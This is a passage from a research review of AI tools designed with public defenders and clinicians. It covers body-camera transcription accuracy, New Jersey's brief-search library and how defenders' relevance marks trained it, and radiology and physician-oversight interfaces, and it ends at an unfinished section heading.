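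Two former University of Chicago students founded JusticeText, a service that analyses body-camera footage. *JusticeText*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute (Sonday, 2025), reports that they developed the first prototypes with attorneys in Chicago. More than 70 public defence agencies now use the service, and the company gathers suggestions through listening sessions and direct contact with users. Sonday says that these suggestions guide product updates but does not mention using them to train a model.

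The features match what the Princeton participants wanted. Lawyers can search transcripts, read summaries, make clips and see automatic flags for Miranda warnings and sobriety tests. According to Axios' *Putting AI to work for public defenders*, they can also enter a theory of the defence, and the software will look for moments that support or undermine it. That could be very useful, but it means giving the software some of the most sensitive information in the case. Co-founder Devshi Mehrotra told Axios that lawyers remain responsible for checking the results.

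Sonday reports that an investigator in Nevada used the tool to review 21 videos, nearly 19 hours of footage, in two hours. In another case, the tool reportedly cut the review of 157 court videos from an estimated 140 hours to 12. Neither example includes a count of the relevant moments the software missed. A defender in Florida reportedly used the tool to find footage that helped reduce a second-degree murder charge to manslaughter. These are the company's success stories, so they do not show how often the tool helps or fails.

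### How accurate are transcripts and video models?

Researchers usually measure transcripts by word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Word error rate treats all errors alike. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives the example of "I was at home". Dropping "at" and adding "not" before it both produce an error rate of 25%, but only the second contradicts the speaker's alibi.

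Speech recognition software transcribes body-camera footage less accurately for the people police are talking to than for the officers themselves. Field, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability*, tested Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognition model, on 20 traffic stops. Fine-tuning reduced its word error rate from 19–23% to about 13% for officers, and from 67–75% to 44–49% for members of the public, who stand further from the camera and speak in short phrases.

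Good transcripts of officers' speech were already useful to the researchers, who wanted to help monitor police. A defender may also need the client's words, to know whether the client agreed to a search or asked for a lawyer. The model also sometimes invented text. Before fine-tuning, it turned a partly audible remark about something that had expired in December into "The fire started in December." After fine-tuning, the invented text was especially hard to spot because it often sounded plausible.

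More recent tests confirm that general models need adapting. In *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, Senthil and Fokoué (2026) reduced the word error rate of a small version of Whisper from 62% to 37% by fine-tuning it on body-camera recordings. They tested it on only six videos, and larger models would probably do better. They also note that general models can mistake "Mirandize" for everyday words, and a search for the term would then miss it.

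In *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in police radio recordings from Baltimore, where Whisper systematically missed common police terms. They used a small set of human transcripts to correct estimates of how often words occurred. The corrected estimates can help a researcher study policing across a city, but a defender cannot use them to find which recording contains a missing word.

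Transcripts may also assign words to the wrong person. *AI vs. human transcription* compares AI transcripts of 176 body-camera videos with human-edited versions. The AI captured much of what was said but was noticeably worse at identifying speakers, especially when several people were talking. A lawyer can use such a transcript to find where people argue in the footage, but not to establish who made a threat.

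Checking the audio is necessary but not foolproof. Harrington and colleagues cite experiments in which reading a transcript influenced what people then heard. In their own test, on clear recordings of 13 young men with regional British accents, errors made up about 10% of the transcripts, and most substituted words changed the meaning. They also found punctuation errors, which can matter in court. *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data* recounts the case of Warren Demesme, who told police, "just give me a lawyer dog." A judge ruled that this reference to a "lawyer dog" was too ambiguous to count as a request for counsel. A comma before "dog" would have shown that Demesme was addressing the officer.

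Transcripts cannot show a silent search or a drawn gun, so defenders also need software that understands images. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from real body-camera footage. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, 33 students labelled clips from 185 hours of public video, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. On one-minute clips, the best of 12 models was right about 77% of the time and the worst 11%. The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, so current ones may do better. Chung thought even 95% would be too low for real use.

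The researchers tested no commercial products, so a defender cannot judge from these results how well JusticeText works. Cheong and colleagues report that defender offices have no public benchmark for auditing vendors' claims. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) likewise reports that there is no standard public test for the complete analysis of conversations in body-camera audio. Its own evaluation uses eight recordings from YouTube.

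EgoPolice may help fill the gap for images, but its labels cover only a few of the events defenders care about. Defenders could help choose more labels, such as a request for a lawyer or consent to a search, and apply them to public footage. This would let them shape how models are tested without sharing a client's file.

### Defenders as critics of forensic software

Defenders also encounter AI as evidence against their clients. Between December 2022 and August 2023, Jin and Salehi interviewed their participants about forensic software, including facial recognition, gunshot detection and programs that interpret mixed DNA. The government chooses these tools, so defenders have no say in their design and can only contest the results.

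Public defenders sometimes do not know that police used software to identify their client. Police may run a photograph through facial recognition, put the suggested person's picture in a line-up and arrest that person when a witness picks it out. Prosecutors then present the witness's identification in court but not the software's result, so the defence usually cannot get a hearing on the software's reliability. One participant said that a system returned about 200 possible matches, but officers had to keep a screenshot of only the first eight.

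DNA software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of a sample. In a mixture from three people, it might be:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the defendant and two strangers contributed / probability of the evidence if three strangers contributed

A ratio of one million means the evidence is a million times more probable under the first explanation. It does not mean the defendant is a million times more likely to be guilty, but participants said jurors often treat a huge number as certainty. The result also depends on which explanations the laboratory compares. A defender might want the laboratory to consider that the defendant's sibling contributed. But some laboratories tell prosecutors about such requests or ask their permission, which can expose the defence's strategy.

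Companies may claim trade secrets and refuse to explain their software, and independent experts are scarce and expensive. When defenders get a chance to examine a program closely, prosecutors or companies sometimes withdraw the evidence, or prosecutors offer a better plea deal. Lawyers must put the current client first, so they may accept a good deal and lose the chance to learn about a flaw that affects later clients.

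Participants wanted independent researchers to test gunshot detectors amid tall buildings and traffic, and DNA programs on mixtures as complex as those in real cases. They also wanted error rates to account for inconclusive results. A defender office could similarly ask a body-camera vendor for tests on noisy recordings with several speakers, run by someone with no financial interest in the result, and for a count of the passages the software could not transcribe.

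## A search tool built with New Jersey's public defenders

New Jersey's public defenders helped build an AI search engine for their office's past legal work. They tried existing products, wrote test queries and judged the results, and researchers at Princeton University used those judgments to train search models. Stammbach and Henderson, who led the technical work, trace the partnership to April 2024, when Phil Murphy, then governor, announced support for it. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2026) launched the tool as the OPD Resource Library on July 8, 2026.

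The tool mainly searches briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court. The office's appellate lawyers filed 381 briefs with the state's Appellate Division in one year, according to the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *FY 2026 Year in Review* (2026). Defenders who get a case outside their usual field often ask colleagues for an old brief on the same issue and reuse its arguments. But the files were scattered across 66 offices, and some were out of date. The office calls piecing together an argument from such files "Frankenbriefing".

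### How the partners chose what to build

Murphy's announcement described "an AI-powered resource", so the partnership began as an AI project, like all 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. The office could still reject a particular kind of AI, and it rejected the first kind its lawyers tried.

NotebookLM, a Google product, answers questions about a set of documents by finding passages that seem relevant and writing an answer based on them. Experienced defenders entered 100 queries into NotebookLM, which had access to a small set of relevant briefs. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* that 66% of the answers had problems. Some contained invented citations or pointed to the wrong source. Others missed a legal nuance or were incomplete, rambling or off topic.

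The 66% combines minor faults, such as a long-winded answer that wastes a minute, with serious ones, such as an invented citation that can damage a client's case and get the lawyer sanctioned. Even so, a defender would have had to check every answer to find the bad ones, which would use up much of the time saved. The trial tested one product at one time, and Stammbach and colleagues expect that such results can change quickly. The office now trains staff to use two other generative tools, Westlaw CoCounsel and the state's NJ AI Assistant.

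The partners also considered a search engine for all state and federal court decisions. Its results could include decisions that a higher court had since overturned, which lawyers cannot rely on. Stammbach and colleagues cite an estimate that appeals courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. Commercial legal databases flag overturned cases, but detecting them automatically is an unsolved research problem.

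The partners settled on the office's own briefs, which defenders already used and trusted. This reduces the problem of outdated law, but a brief from 2005 may still rely on a case that courts have since overturned. The library therefore also includes internal documents and public directives, some of which warn about overturned cases. Defenders still have to check that the cases cited in an old brief are good law.

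Using the office's own briefs also avoided many confidentiality problems, because the office controls those briefs, while prosecutors may forbid defenders to put evidence into an AI system. However, the Princeton interviews, which began almost a year after Murphy's announcement, suggested that legal research takes up a fairly small part of a defender's day. The library makes that research easier but doesn't help defenders review hours of body-camera footage.

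### How the library finds a passage

The library holds 2,896 briefs from the past 25 years, 168 internal documents and 351 public directives. A whole brief is too long to be a useful search result, since it may cover several legal issues. A language model therefore split the documents wherever the subject changed, producing about 140,000 paragraphs averaging 134 words.

The search relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with related meanings similar vectors. The system compares the vector of a query with the vectors of the paragraphs and returns the closest ones. A common measure of closeness is:

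Similarity = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (length of q × length of p)

Here q is the query's vector and p is a paragraph's vector. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose these had only two. A query about searching a car has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a paragraph about traffic stops has (0.6, 0.8), and a paragraph about sentencing has (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1. The traffic paragraph scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the sentencing paragraph scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the traffic paragraph comes first.

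This method can find passages that use different words from the query. One defender asked, "Is consent to search valid if the motor vehicle stop was illegal?" A paragraph that answers this question doesn't use the word "illegal", but contains the argument that the court must exclude the evidence because police "unlawfully prolonged the detention" before they asked for consent.

The library shows five results by default, each with its title and filing date. Defenders can open the original PDF, where the system has highlighted the passage. A language model also summarizes the legal issue and the facts of each case, but only to help lawyers decide which briefs to open. The designers tried to keep these summaries out of court filings by showing them only after a defender clicks, adding a warning in large bold type that they may contain errors, and blocking copying and pasting. The tool runs open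 models inside the state's computer network, and only the office's staff can access it.

### From defenders' marks to training data

Experienced defenders tested the library in three rounds and submitted 194 queries. For each query, they could mark up to five returned paragraphs as relevant or irrelevant and add a written comment. They commented on 55.2% of the queries and marked 85.6% of the returned paragraphs, judging 66% of those relevant. Anyone who opened all five results would therefore have found about three useful ones on average, which is probably the most direct evidence that the library helps with legal research.

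The marks yielded 563 pairs of a query and a relevant paragraph. This is a small number for training a search model, and the researchers also needed the queries to test their models. So they used the pairs to produce a much larger set of artificial ones:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, an open language model, to work backwards. It received a paragraph that a defender had judged and learned to produce the query that had led to it.
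2. This query generator then wrote queries for other paragraphs in the collection.
3. The team fine-tuned a reranker, a second model that re-scores search results, on the defenders' marks. It read each artificial query together with its paragraph, and the team discarded pairs with low scores.
4. Defenders had rarely marked tables of contents, statements of facts or procedural passages as relevant. Another language model removed paragraphs of this kind.
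5. The researchers fine-tuned search models on the remaining pairs.

In the last step, each training batch contains 128 queries with their matching paragraphs. The model's weights change to reduce this quantity for every query:

Loss = −log(e^s(right paragraph) / sum of e^s over all 128 paragraphs)

The score s is the similarity between the query and a paragraph, multiplied by a constant. If the right paragraph scores far above the other 127, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. Otherwise, training moves the query's vector closer to the right paragraph's and away from the rest. The model also learns from bad pairs, so an unrealistic query trains it to match the wrong texts.

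Defenders' real queries average nine words, and some are as short as "803(c)(27)", the number of a rule of evidence. Without fine-tuning, Llama tended to write long questions, such as whether plaintiffs with a certain kind of pension plan could sue for breach of fiduciary duty. After fine-tuning on the defenders' pairs, it wrote "what is the current status of the law on large capacity magazines?", which a public defender might plausibly type.

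The judgments in this project train a model on how defenders search in general, so they can improve results for queries that nobody has marked. In the Legal Track, a lawyer's judgments trained a classifier for a single request, and lawyers had to make new judgments for the next lawsuit. The researchers read the written comments to work out what a defender had been looking for, and consulted them when building a second test.

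The first version of the library used NV-Embed, an off-the-shelf embedding model. According to Stammbach and Henderson, the library now uses customized models for search. The defenders' feedback has thus changed the model weights in a working tool, which is rare among participatory projects.

### Two tests and what they measure

The researchers measured search quality with Recall@5, the share of all relevant passages that appear among the first five results. If four passages are relevant to a query about strip searches and two of them are among the first five results, Recall@5 is 2/4, or 50%. The final score is the average over all queries.

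The team ran two versions of the test. The internal one uses the office's documents and the defenders' own marks. The office cannot publish its internal documents, so the team also built a public version with 170 of the defenders' queries, leaving out any that contained personal information. Its documents are 505 publicly available appellate briefs from 2023 to 2025 and the 351 directives. Members of the research team, guided by the defenders' marks and comments, judged 543 paragraphs relevant. Google's Gemma 4 model replaced names and other details that could identify the parties. The team reviewed 25 paragraphs that Gemma had left unchanged and found no personal information.

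The public version lets other researchers work on defenders' real queries without seeing a client's file. Eight off-the-shelf models also ranked similarly on the two tests, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order on both.

### What made the search better or worse

The researchers fine-tuned four small search models on several kinds of data, including two existing datasets. BarExam QA uses questions from the American bar exam, and LePaRD links text from court opinions to the passage that the judge quotes next. Llama generated the "naive" artificial data before being fine-tuned, though its instructions included four real examples. The table gives Recall@5 for one model, E5-large-v2, and the average change across all four.

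| Training data | E5-large-v2, internal test (%) | E5-large-v2, public test (%) | Average change, internal (points) | Average change, public (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (the model as released) | 29.61 | 27.40 | – | – |
| Bar exam questions | 32.03 | 28.11 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Quotations in court opinions | 20.01 | 19.41 | −10.5 | −9.0 |
| Naive artificial queries | 25.35 | 23.76 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
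| Artificial queries shaped by defenders' marks | 29.84 | 31.09 | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| The same, with query expansion | 33.71 | 36.26 | +4.1 | +6.2 |

Training on court quotations lowered scores the most. It made all four models worse on both tests, which shows that legal data does not always improve a legal tool. The effect of the bar exam data is less clear, since three of the four models improved slightly. The average fell only because the fourth, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, lost eight points on the internal test and four on the public one.

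The defenders' marks clearly improved the artificial data. E5-large-v2 scored 4.5 points higher on the internal test and 7.3 points higher on the public test when trained on queries shaped by those marks than when trained on the naive ones. But its internal score with the shaped queries was only 0.24 points above the released model's, well within the 1.37-point margin of error. Training on bar exam questions raised the internal score by more than two points. The defenders' feedback mostly prevented the harm that naive artificial data would have done, and it added a modest improvement on the public test.

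Much of the remaining gain came with query expansion. Before the search, Llama identifies the legal issue behind a query, states the relevant rule, applies it and draws a conclusion, as law students learn to do. It then writes a longer query that includes useful legal terms. For "merger", it might add "merger of offenses" and "double jeopardy". The researchers expanded both the training queries and the test queries. The defenders' marks and this general method of legal analysis therefore jointly produced the rise from 29.61% to 33.71% on the internal test and from 27.40% to 36.26% on the public test.

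A larger model helped at least as much. With no extra training, Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 40.19% on the internal test and 37.08% on the public one. Stammbach and colleagues suggest that a lack of suitable data may limit search for public defenders more than model size does. Their results only partly support this, since moving to the larger model raised recall by about ten points on both tests. They did not fine-tune the larger models, which might also gain from defenders' data. A small model still has an advantage for a public office because it needs less computing power to run on the office's own servers.

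The reranker results are stronger evidence that the defenders' marks are useful. The researchers trained the reranker to predict whether a defender would mark a result as relevant. They used 80% of the queries for training and the other 20%, about 39 queries, for testing.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approve every result | 67.1 | 100 | 80.3 | 67.1 |
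| Qwen3-Reranker-8B as released | 71.9 | 97.8 | 82.9 | 74.5 |
| The same, fine-tuned on defenders' marks | 87.0 | 89.9 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

Most results were relevant, so a program that approved everything would have an F1 of 80.3%. Five of the six off-the-shelf rerankers scored lower. Fine-tuning cut the share of bad results among those the Qwen reranker approved from 28% to 13%, but the reranker then rejected about 10% of the good results, up from 2%. Defenders looking for a starting point would probably accept this, because they can do without one of several good briefs, but the same loss could be serious in a search for a missing Miranda warning.

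### Searches that fail

The library handled the query "reverse 404(b)" badly. Rule 404(b) limits the use of a person's other misdeeds as evidence that the person acted the same way again. Prosecutors usually offer such evidence against a defendant, and the defence tries to keep it out. In a reverse 404(b) argument, the defence offers evidence of someone else's misdeeds to suggest that that person committed the crime. Briefs on the two subjects share almost all their vocabulary, so a search based on similarity can easily mix them up, even though one kind is meant to keep evidence out and the other to get it admitted. A defender who knows the phrase will see at once that the results are wrong.

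Stammbach and colleagues found that defenders received unhelpful results for 38% of keyword-style queries, the highest rate for any search strategy. Lawyers learned to search this way on older legal databases, but embedding models work better with full sentences. The office could train its lawyers to write longer queries, but it would probably be easier to add a conventional keyword search, which reliably finds an exact rule number.

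Some questions need more than a search for similar text. One defender asked whether any published New Jersey opinion had addressed *Counterman v. Colorado*. To answer, a system would have to find every published state opinion that cites the case and read each one to see whether it discusses the main arguments. Another defender asked whether *State v. Pena-Flores* was still good law, which a collection of old briefs cannot settle by itself. The researchers suggest a model that runs several searches in a row and reads the results. They would also need to expand the collection, which does not contain all state court opinions.

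These failures are also the hardest to learn from. If none of the five results is relevant, the defender can reject them all but cannot point to the right paragraph, so the query generator gets no good pair for that query. A comment such as "I meant evidence about a third party" would help a person fix the problem, but this training process cannot use it.

### How far to trust the scores

The internal test favours NV-Embed because, in the first version of the library, the defenders saw only the five paragraphs that NV-Embed had ranked highest. NV-Embed had therefore found every paragraph they marked as relevant, so its recall on examples from that version is 100%. NV-Embed scored 51.85% on the internal test, ten points above any other model, but 31.27% on the public one, where Qwen3-Embedding-8B and two other models beat it.

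This also puts every other model at a disadvantage. A new model may find an excellent paragraph that no defender saw, and the test will count it as a miss. The Legal Track addressed this by having reviewers judge a sample that included documents no team had selected. For the public test, the Princeton team collected 110 to 160 candidate paragraphs per query. Most came from NV-Embed, but some came from a keyword search or resembled paragraphs that defenders had marked. Language models narrowed these down to at most seven per query for people to review, so relevant paragraphs may still be missing from the answer key.

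Both tests also overlap with the training data. The researchers trained the query generator on the same defenders' queries they later used to test the search models, so its artificial queries may resemble the test queries more than they resemble a new user's queries. For the public test, a reranker trained on the defenders' marks helped choose the paragraphs that people reviewed, and such a reranker also filtered the training data. This may partly explain why E5-large-v2 gained 3.68 points on the public test and only 0.24 on the internal test.

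Another experiment suggests a different explanation. The researchers gave ModernBERT extra training on American court opinions, then fine-tuned both this model and an unaltered copy on the shaped queries. The extra training added 4.65 points on the public test but only 0.48 on the internal one. Both copies were trained on the same filtered queries, so the filter cannot explain why the gain was smaller on the internal test. That test may be poor at detecting improvements because it counts so few paragraphs as relevant. Holding some queries back from the generator, as the team did for the reranker, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

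People also disagreed about what is relevant. An independent annotator with law school experience judged 100 pairs from the public test, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own using Cohen's kappa:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between the independent annotator and the team had a kappa of 0.36, which the researchers call fair agreement. Two people would get the same kappa if they agreed on 68% of the pairs and chance alone would produce 50% (0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36). In about two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator had accepted a slightly relevant paragraph that the team rejected. A stricter or looser standard would therefore change the scores, though it might affect all models similarly. The figure does not measure how often two public defenders would agree, because neither set of labels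 came from a practising defender in the office.

The defenders who wrote and judged queries were all experienced. They are good judges of legal quality because they can recognize a strong argument and notice when a brief is out of date. But the library should be most useful to a lawyer who is new to a subject, who may not know the term "reverse 404(b)" and might describe the facts of the case instead. A dense paragraph that a senior appellate lawyer finds useful could also be a poor introduction for a beginner. Queries from newer lawyers would show whether the library serves them equally well.

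### Time saved and actual use

Jennifer Sellitti, who heads the office, told an OECD meeting in 2025 that gathering the core arguments for a brief once took hours and "now takes seconds". This is plausible for the search itself, since a computer can compare a query with 140,000 paragraphs almost instantly. But defenders still have to read the old brief, check that its cases remain valid and adapt the argument to their client. Stammbach and Henderson quote Sellitti's claim without a measurement to support it, and the office's *Year in Review* describes time savings without giving a figure. The office has not published a comparison of how long this work took before and after the library was introduced.

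There is just as little evidence of use. At the launch, the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender gave the size of the collection but not the number of users or searches. The ABA Journal's *New Jersey introduces 'first-of-its-kind' AI tool for public defenders* reports Sellitti's hope that lawyers will spend more time with clients, but it gives no usage figures either. In August 2026, Stammbach and Henderson reported Sellitti's view that lawyers now have more time with clients. They gave no data to support this, and the office had announced the launch only five weeks earlier.

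The office could learn a lot from simple records, such as how many lawyers return after their first search and how often they open one of the five briefs. It could test whether the library saves time by giving some offices access before others and comparing how long similar briefs take. The library's effect on clients would be harder to detect, because an appeal's outcome depends on far more than how quickly a lawyer found an argument.

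The researchers have released a public dataset, the trained models and the code, which other defender offices can build on. Those offices would still need their own briefs and some local testing, since the queries come from one office and often concern New Jersey law. The New Jersey project took more than two years from announcement to launch, and few offices have a university partner for such a project. Stammbach and Henderson advise offices to start by putting one person in charge of AI, who can work out what the lawyers need and negotiate with vendors on that basis.

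## Interfaces designed with radiologists and outpatient physicians

New Jersey's public defenders judged the results of a working search engine, and their judgments helped train it. Microsoft and Google involved clinicians earlier. A Microsoft-led team worked with radiologists and other doctors to find uses for vision-language models before building any tool. Google asked outpatient physicians to design a screen for checking an AI's medical notes, but they had no say in the task itself.

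### From model capabilities to sketches

*Multimodal Healthcare AI* (Yildirim, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the three-phase Microsoft-led project. The researchers started from what vision-language models could already do, such as drafting a report from an X-ray or finding images that match a description. In seven half-hour conversations, a radiologist and a general practitioner on the team explained how they worked with images and reports. Two small groups then brainstormed for two hours each. Each group had a clinician, an AI researcher and a specialist in how people use computers.

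The clinicians could reject ideas before anyone built them. One team member suggested that AI could list its findings as bullet points while the radiologist still dictated the report, to reduce the risk of errors. The radiologists objected that this would not save them time. One recalled a dictation program that had transcribed "abdominal viscera" as "animal viscera", and the radiologists did not want to spend more time correcting a machine.

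In the second phase, the team chose four ideas and made clickable mockups of them. The mockups showed real chest X-rays and reports from a public dataset but had no working model behind them. The researchers wanted to know whether each idea would be useful, not how well a particular model performed. They included tasks for which a mediocre model might be good enough, because AI projects tend to focus on expert decisions where errors are most dangerous.

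Finally, the researchers showed the sketches to 13 clinicians from outside the team in one-hour video calls. Five were radiologists and eight were other doctors who use radiologists' reports. The researchers found them through professional contacts. Most held academic posts and already knew something about AI, so they may have been more open to it than their colleagues. On the scale that Delgado and colleagues describe, the researchers only consulted these 13, while the team's own clinicians collaborated on the design.

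### Which ideas the clinicians valued

| Concept | Shown to | What they valued | Conditions they set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft report | Radiologists | Less dictation, especially for CT scans | Most would correct no more than one draft in ten |
| Report with added help | Other clinicians | Clicking on a finding to see it in the image; automatic measurements | Specific tools instead of a chatbot |
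| Image search | Both | Similar cases from their own hospital; normal images for a patient's age and sex | Examples to compare, without a verdict |
| Imaging history | Both | A summary of past operations, chronic conditions and changes | Even a rough text summary would help |

The researchers obtained figures on acceptable accuracy only for draft reports. For the other concepts, the clinicians described what kinds of mistakes or answers would worry them. An oncologist, for example, said that an assistant should refuse to confirm that a patient has no small pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse).

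All 13 highly valued the imaging history. One clinician spent about half the working day chasing notes and pre-existing conditions, and another would have liked a red flag beside the old report most worth opening. Yildirim and colleagues compare summarizing the history to work a medical student could do, and suggest that an adequate summary may be better than none. The clinicians asked for links to the original images so they could check the summary. As with defenders' AI transcripts, these checks would not reveal what had been left out, such as an old nodule.

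Image search would probably save less time, since the clinicians looked for similar images only about once a week. They wanted to search their own hospital's records because scans found online often came from different machines and patients. Several said they had no time for a chatbot or did not trust its answers. They would rather have a button for a specific job, such as comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest.

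### Why a draft report can cost time

All five radiologists thought draft reports would be valuable if the model was nearly always right. Three were willing to correct one draft in ten, and a fourth was willing to correct five to ten in a hundred. The fifth, a trainee, would accept correcting three in ten because the drafts could boost a beginner's confidence even if they did not reduce the work.

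A draft saves time only if reading and correcting it takes less time than dictating a report from scratch:

Reading time + (share of drafts with errors × correction time) < dictation time

Suppose a radiologist needs 30 seconds to dictate a report, 15 seconds to read a draft and 60 seconds to correct a bad one. If one draft in ten is bad, the average time per report is 15 + 0.1 × 60 = 21 seconds, which saves nine seconds. If three in ten are bad, the average is 33 seconds, and dictating would be faster. The drafts save time only if fewer than one in four is bad.

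The formula leaves out the time spent looking at the image, because the radiologist has to do that anyway. The trainee said a draft would not change how they searched an image for problems. Another radiologist could handle a simple X-ray in ten seconds, so a draft could save almost no time, but they still found the constant dictation tiring. Drafts could save more time on CT scans, which take 10 to 20 minutes to review. Radiologists also wanted help with body parts outside their specialty.

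The answer "one in ten" is a limit on extra work and a poor guide to safety. A radiologist can quickly delete an invented finding, but a missed tumour may harm the patient if nobody notices it. The researchers' question counted each as one bad draft. The five radiologists were also guessing, since they had not corrected any drafts from a working model. Hospitals may also find it hard to check whether a model meets such a limit. Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal (2026), in *Multimodal AI in Healthcare*, list invented findings and the lack of standardized clinical evaluation among the field's persistent problems.

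The radiologists suggested ways to make corrections easier. They wanted to see findings as bullet points beside the full text, so that deleting a bullet would also remove the sentence from the report. They also wanted findings ranked by importance, with a number for the model's confidence. Some preferred to write the "impression" themselves. This part of the report, which one radiologist called the "doctor bit", interprets the findings for the treating doctor.

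### Who should see a warning about a feeding tube?

An intensive care doctor in the Microsoft-led project wanted to search for X-rays of patients who had both pneumonia and a misplaced feeding tube. Several of the same researchers studied feeding tubes in more detail at a British hospital. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 people involved in feeding tube care about software that would check a tube's position on a chest X-ray.

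A nasogastric tube runs through the nose into the stomach. If it enters the lungs instead, feeding the patient through it can be fatal. Thieme and colleagues cite estimates that up to 3% of tubes end up in the airways and that up to 40% of these cause complications. Britain uses about a million tubes a year, so as many as 12,000 patients could have complications.

In an earlier experiment cited by Thieme and colleagues, five clinicians reviewed 335 X-rays and decided whether it was safe to feed the patient. Their accuracy was 69% without AI and 78% with it. A hospital using such software also has to decide who should get its results, and when. Intensive care doctors often look at these X-rays before a radiologist has written a report, so a warning sent only to the radiologist might arrive too late. But a warning at the bedside would reach someone with less training in reading images.

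The interviews revealed trade-offs between users, stages of work and designs. Thieme and colleagues recommend building AI into the safety checks staff already do, because a separate AI opinion would give them one more thing to verify. From the interviews, the researchers also learned of unusual cases, biases in the data and recording habits that affect how developers label X-rays. So practitioners can influence training data by explaining how a hospital produces its records, even if they never rate a model's output.

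### Similar hospitals in Denmark and Kenya

Zając, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, started from radiologists' work instead of from what models could do. They spent 67 hours watching 18 radiologists and four radiographers (the staff who take the images) at nine medical sites in Denmark and Kenya. During breaks in the work, they asked questions such as "Can you imagine how AI could help you right now?"

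The researchers found that chest X-ray work in Denmark and Kenya depended more on the type of site than on the country. Large specialist hospitals in the two countries resembled each other more than either resembled a small clinic in its own country. The researchers had expected stark differences between the countries because Denmark has one radiologist for about 12,000 people and Kenya has one for about 265,000.

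Radiologists in both countries wanted AI to do five things:

- distribute X-rays between junior and senior colleagues when a backlog builds up
- flag emergencies that the referring doctor had not expected
- give a second opinion on difficult or subtle findings
- measure features and compare them with earlier images
- check finished reports for missed or misinterpreted findings

The value of each function depended on the workplace. The head of radiology at a large Kenyan hospital proposed the first function to clear a backlog of 500 X-rays. Junior radiologists would check the images that the AI classified as normal, and senior radiologists would take the rest. That split would not work at a hospital with one radiologist. The only radiologist at a small Kenyan hospital wanted a second opinion, which radiologists at larger hospitals could get by asking a colleague.

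The same finding can call for different software in different settings. Most radiologists thought a warning about pneumothorax would be extremely useful, but a Danish specialist who read X-rays taken after surgery, when the condition is fairly common, said it was easy to see without help. At one Kenyan hospital, every examination arrived marked as urgent, although almost none were, so radiologists ignored the label. Zając and colleagues recommend letting each site decide which findings count as emergencies.

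What makes a report good also depends on who reads it, and a draft that suits a hospital specialist could be dangerously brief for a remote clinic. The British and American radiologists who commented on the Microsoft-led team's sketches favoured short, standardized findings. A radiologist in Nairobi wrote longer guidance for remote clinics. Nurses and clinical officers there might give a child antibiotics because the report mentioned pneumonia, even if the child had no fever or cough.

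Radiologists in both projects wanted help comparing a new image with old ones. The two teams used different methods in different countries, so together they are stronger evidence of this need than either small study alone. The report checker is an interesting alternative to the draft report. Radiologists would write as usual and get an alert only if the software's findings differed from theirs, so they would not have to read a draft for every patient. Frequent false alarms could still use up the time saved.

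The radiologists suggested these functions after the project plan had fixed the choice of chest X-rays, the intended users and the available data, so the team could not build every idea. Thirteen of the 18 radiologists had some experience with AI, but only one used it in daily practice.

### Google's "clinician cockpit"

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces a restricted version, g-AMIE, which asks about symptoms but must not give the patient personal medical advice. A physician later reviews its notes on a screen the team called the "clinician cockpit" and decides what to tell the patient.

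To design the screen, the researchers held one-hour video calls with 10 outpatient physicians with six to more than 30 years of experience. In the first half, they asked how the physicians took over a patient from a colleague and made decisions. They then explained that an AI would question patients and ask the physician to approve its diagnosis and treatment plan, like a trainee checking in by text message. The physicians spent 20 minutes silently designing their ideal screen, then explained it.

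The researchers drew three themes from these sessions:

1. All the physicians wanted a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts. "Subjective" covers what the patient reports, "objective" covers measurements and test results, "assessment" gives the possible diagnoses, and "plan" sets out the next steps.
2. They wanted to read the whole conversation, so that they could see how the AI had reached its conclusions.
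3. They wanted to edit every part of the note before the patient received any advice.

The finished screen has the conversation on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

All three requests are visible in the finished screen. But the physicians had no say in whether AI should interview patients, because that was a premise of the exercise. Their advice was also fairly predictable. Doctors have used SOAP notes for decades, so a designer who knew medical records might have chosen the format without consulting physicians.

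In interviews, seven physicians who later used the screen described problems that the sketches had not resolved. They found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for patients, other doctors and billing staff at once. They wanted bullet points instead of the AI's long paragraphs, and a label showing whether the patient was in an emergency department or an ordinary clinic. Two choices were also too few, since a physician might want to phone the patient, order a test or send an ambulance. A second round of design with real notes could have revealed many of these problems before the main study.

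### How g-AMIE performed in simulated consultations

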